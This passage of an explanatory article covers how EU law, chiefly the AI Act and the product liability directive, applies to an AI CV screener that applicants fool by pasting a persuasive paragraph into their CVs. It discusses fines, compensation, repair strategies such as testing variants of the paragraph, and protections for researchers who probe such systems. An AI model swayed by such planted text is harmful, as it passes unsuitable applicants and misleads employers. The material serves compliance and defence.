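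Employers must also keep the system logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. The applicant in the specimen may spread fifty tries over a year, so an employer that deletes logs after six months could lose the records of early tries before any pattern appears. Providers can recommend a longer period in the instructions, as far as data protection law allows.

### Authorities and fines

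If an authority has sufficient reason to think the screener presents a risk, it must check the system against all the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, it then gives a provider that has broken the rules no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The specimen's four testers worked 600 hours in total, almost 19 eight-hour days each. A provider might therefore have to disable the screener before finishing a new test.

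The law firm CMS notes that authorities can, under certain conditions, obtain test data and source code. An authority could use these to check how the provider arrived at 2% and to run new tests with the paragraph added.

The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists the fines. A provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, which include meeting the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and taking corrective action, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to deployers that breach Article 26. For smaller companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. The maximum fine would be €600,000 for a small provider with a turnover of €20 million and €30 million for a large one with a turnover of €1 billion.

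A provider is not fined merely because somebody fooled its system. Its reaction matters more, since authorities must consider negligence, cooperation, efforts to limit the harm and whether the provider reported the problem itself. Incorrect or misleading answers to an authority's request carry a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider that answered "2%" while its own monitoring showed 11.8% would risk that fine.

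The list of breaches that carry the €15 million ceiling doesn't name Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, so penalties for breaching them depend more on national law. The rules are stricter for a company that develops both a general-purpose model and a screener built on it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation, puts the Commission's AI Office in sole charge of such providers and lets it impose fines up to the same ceiling for breaching any applicable provision.

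### Who could claim compensation

The AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation, but product liability law sometimes does. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without requiring the injured person to prove fault. AI systems and software as a service count as products (Pliauskaite, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, 2024). The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it would still apply to a product that goes on sale in November 2027, early enough to avoid the AI Act's requirements.

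A wrongly screened applicant almost certainly couldn't claim under this Directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. An applicant denied an interview loses a chance of income, but the recitals state that pure economic loss and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. Someone who became ill after a rejection would still have to show that a lack of safety in the screener caused the illness.

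The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes the Directive as covering damage to natural persons, so the employer can't claim under it either. Applicants would have to rely on equality or data protection law. The employer would have to rely on its contract with the provider, where a written promise of 2% could matter.

The Directive matters more for systems that can injure people. For example, a worker might lose a finger in a factory press because a colleague used tape to disable the sensor that should stop the press when a hand comes near. Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements.

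A declared level can raise the degree of safety people are entitled to expect. If the instructions state that the sensor detects 99.99% of hands, and nobody tested it with tape, the worker can argue that the figure overstated the product's safety. Stating a lower figure or warning about tape gives the manufacturer only limited protection because, according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

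The colleague's tape doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the injury. But if the injured worker had applied the tape, the court could reduce the compensation or refuse it. If the sensor were a camera that someone had fooled with a printed pattern, the worker could also cite any cybersecurity rules the manufacturer had broken, because a court presumes a defect when the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

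If a claim is plausible, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including figures it never published, with protection for trade secrets. For a high-risk system, that evidence could include test reports, monitoring data and users' complaints. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. According to EUbusiness, a court may also accept that a defect was likely where proof is excessively difficult. A manufacturer that advertised a good average while its files showed that people could easily defeat the product would be in a weak position.

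### Does blocking the paragraph restore the figure?

The quickest fix is to reject any CV that contains the paragraph. Suppose 10% of suitable applicants also pasted it in because they read the same forum.

| | False-pass rate | False-reject rate | Accuracy, half of applicants suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 11.8% | 3.6% | 92.3% |
| After rejecting every CV with the paragraph | 1.8% | 13.6% | 92.3% |
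| After ignoring the paragraph and judging the rest | 2.0% | 4.0% | 97.0% |

The crude repair brings the false-pass rate below the declared 2% but leaves accuracy unchanged, because it replaces wrong passes with wrong rejections. Ignoring the paragraph restores both rates, unless someone finds a variant that works.

Blocking a single wording improves the other two kinds of figure much less. In the example with ten pairs of phrases, 500 unsuitable applicants each had 16 rewordings that passed. If the provider blocks one of the 16 for each of them, the worst-case false-pass rate stays at 12%, because each applicant still has 15 left. The share who get through within fifty tries falls only from 7.5% to 7.2%.

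A provider that wants to restore its figures should therefore test variants of the paragraph as well. If 300 randomly chosen variants all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the pass rate for such variants. New testers should then try to defeat the repair, because KataGo's weakness persisted after training against the attack that had exposed it. The provider also has to repeat the original accuracy test, because the repair may have changed decisions about people who never saw the forum.

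### When a retrained screener needs a new assessment

A provider must check the system against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment before sale, and again after a *substantial modification*. Under Article 3(23), this is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

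A filter that ignores one paragraph would probably not qualify if the provider had planned for such filters. Retraining the whole model on new CVs is more likely to qualify, because it can change the error rates for every group of applicants. A provider can reduce the uncertainty by describing future retraining, and the tests each version must pass, in the first assessment. Under the definition, even an improvement might require a new assessment, because a change that makes the screener harder to fool also "affects" compliance in the ordinary sense of the word.

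For a CV screener, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so repeating it adds no independent check. The provider should still measure accuracy and robustness again, because the declared levels were measured on an earlier version.

If a screener went on sale before December 2027, a significant redesign would make it subject to the Act's requirements for the first time. Its provider therefore has a reason to block the paragraphs that make it fail one at a time, instead of doing a redesign that might solve the problem.

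### Researchers who search for failures

The AI Act neither punishes outside researchers for probing a high-risk system nor gives them general protection. Its fines for high-risk systems apply to providers, deployers and other companies in the supply chain. Even if a researcher counts as an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15(5), that paragraph only requires the provider to build a resilient system.

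The researcher's legal risk comes from other laws. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to criminalise intentional access to an information system "without right" by breaking a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. Sending a CV through a public form hardly fits that description, but logging in with a recruiter's borrowed account may. A researcher who invents applicants may also break the website's terms and waste recruiters' time, and one who uses real people's CVs needs a legal basis under data protection law. National rules differ, and Belgium protects researchers who look for security flaws under conditions such as prompt reporting, but it isn't clear that a persuasive paragraph in a CV counts as a security flaw.

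The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, including people who learned of a breach while applying for a job. A job applicant who reasonably believes that the provider or employer is breaking the Act, and reports it through the proper channels, may therefore be protected from retaliation, but a university researcher with no work-related connection to either company would not be. Both can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 without publishing the failing input.

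Testing with written permission is much safer. A provider could give researchers access to a copy of the screener that has no real vacancies attached, and promise not to sue those who follow its rules and report what they find. It would then hear about some paragraphs before they reach the forum. If one revealed a breach of the Act, the provider could itself report the breach to the authority, which counts in its favour when the authority sets a fine.
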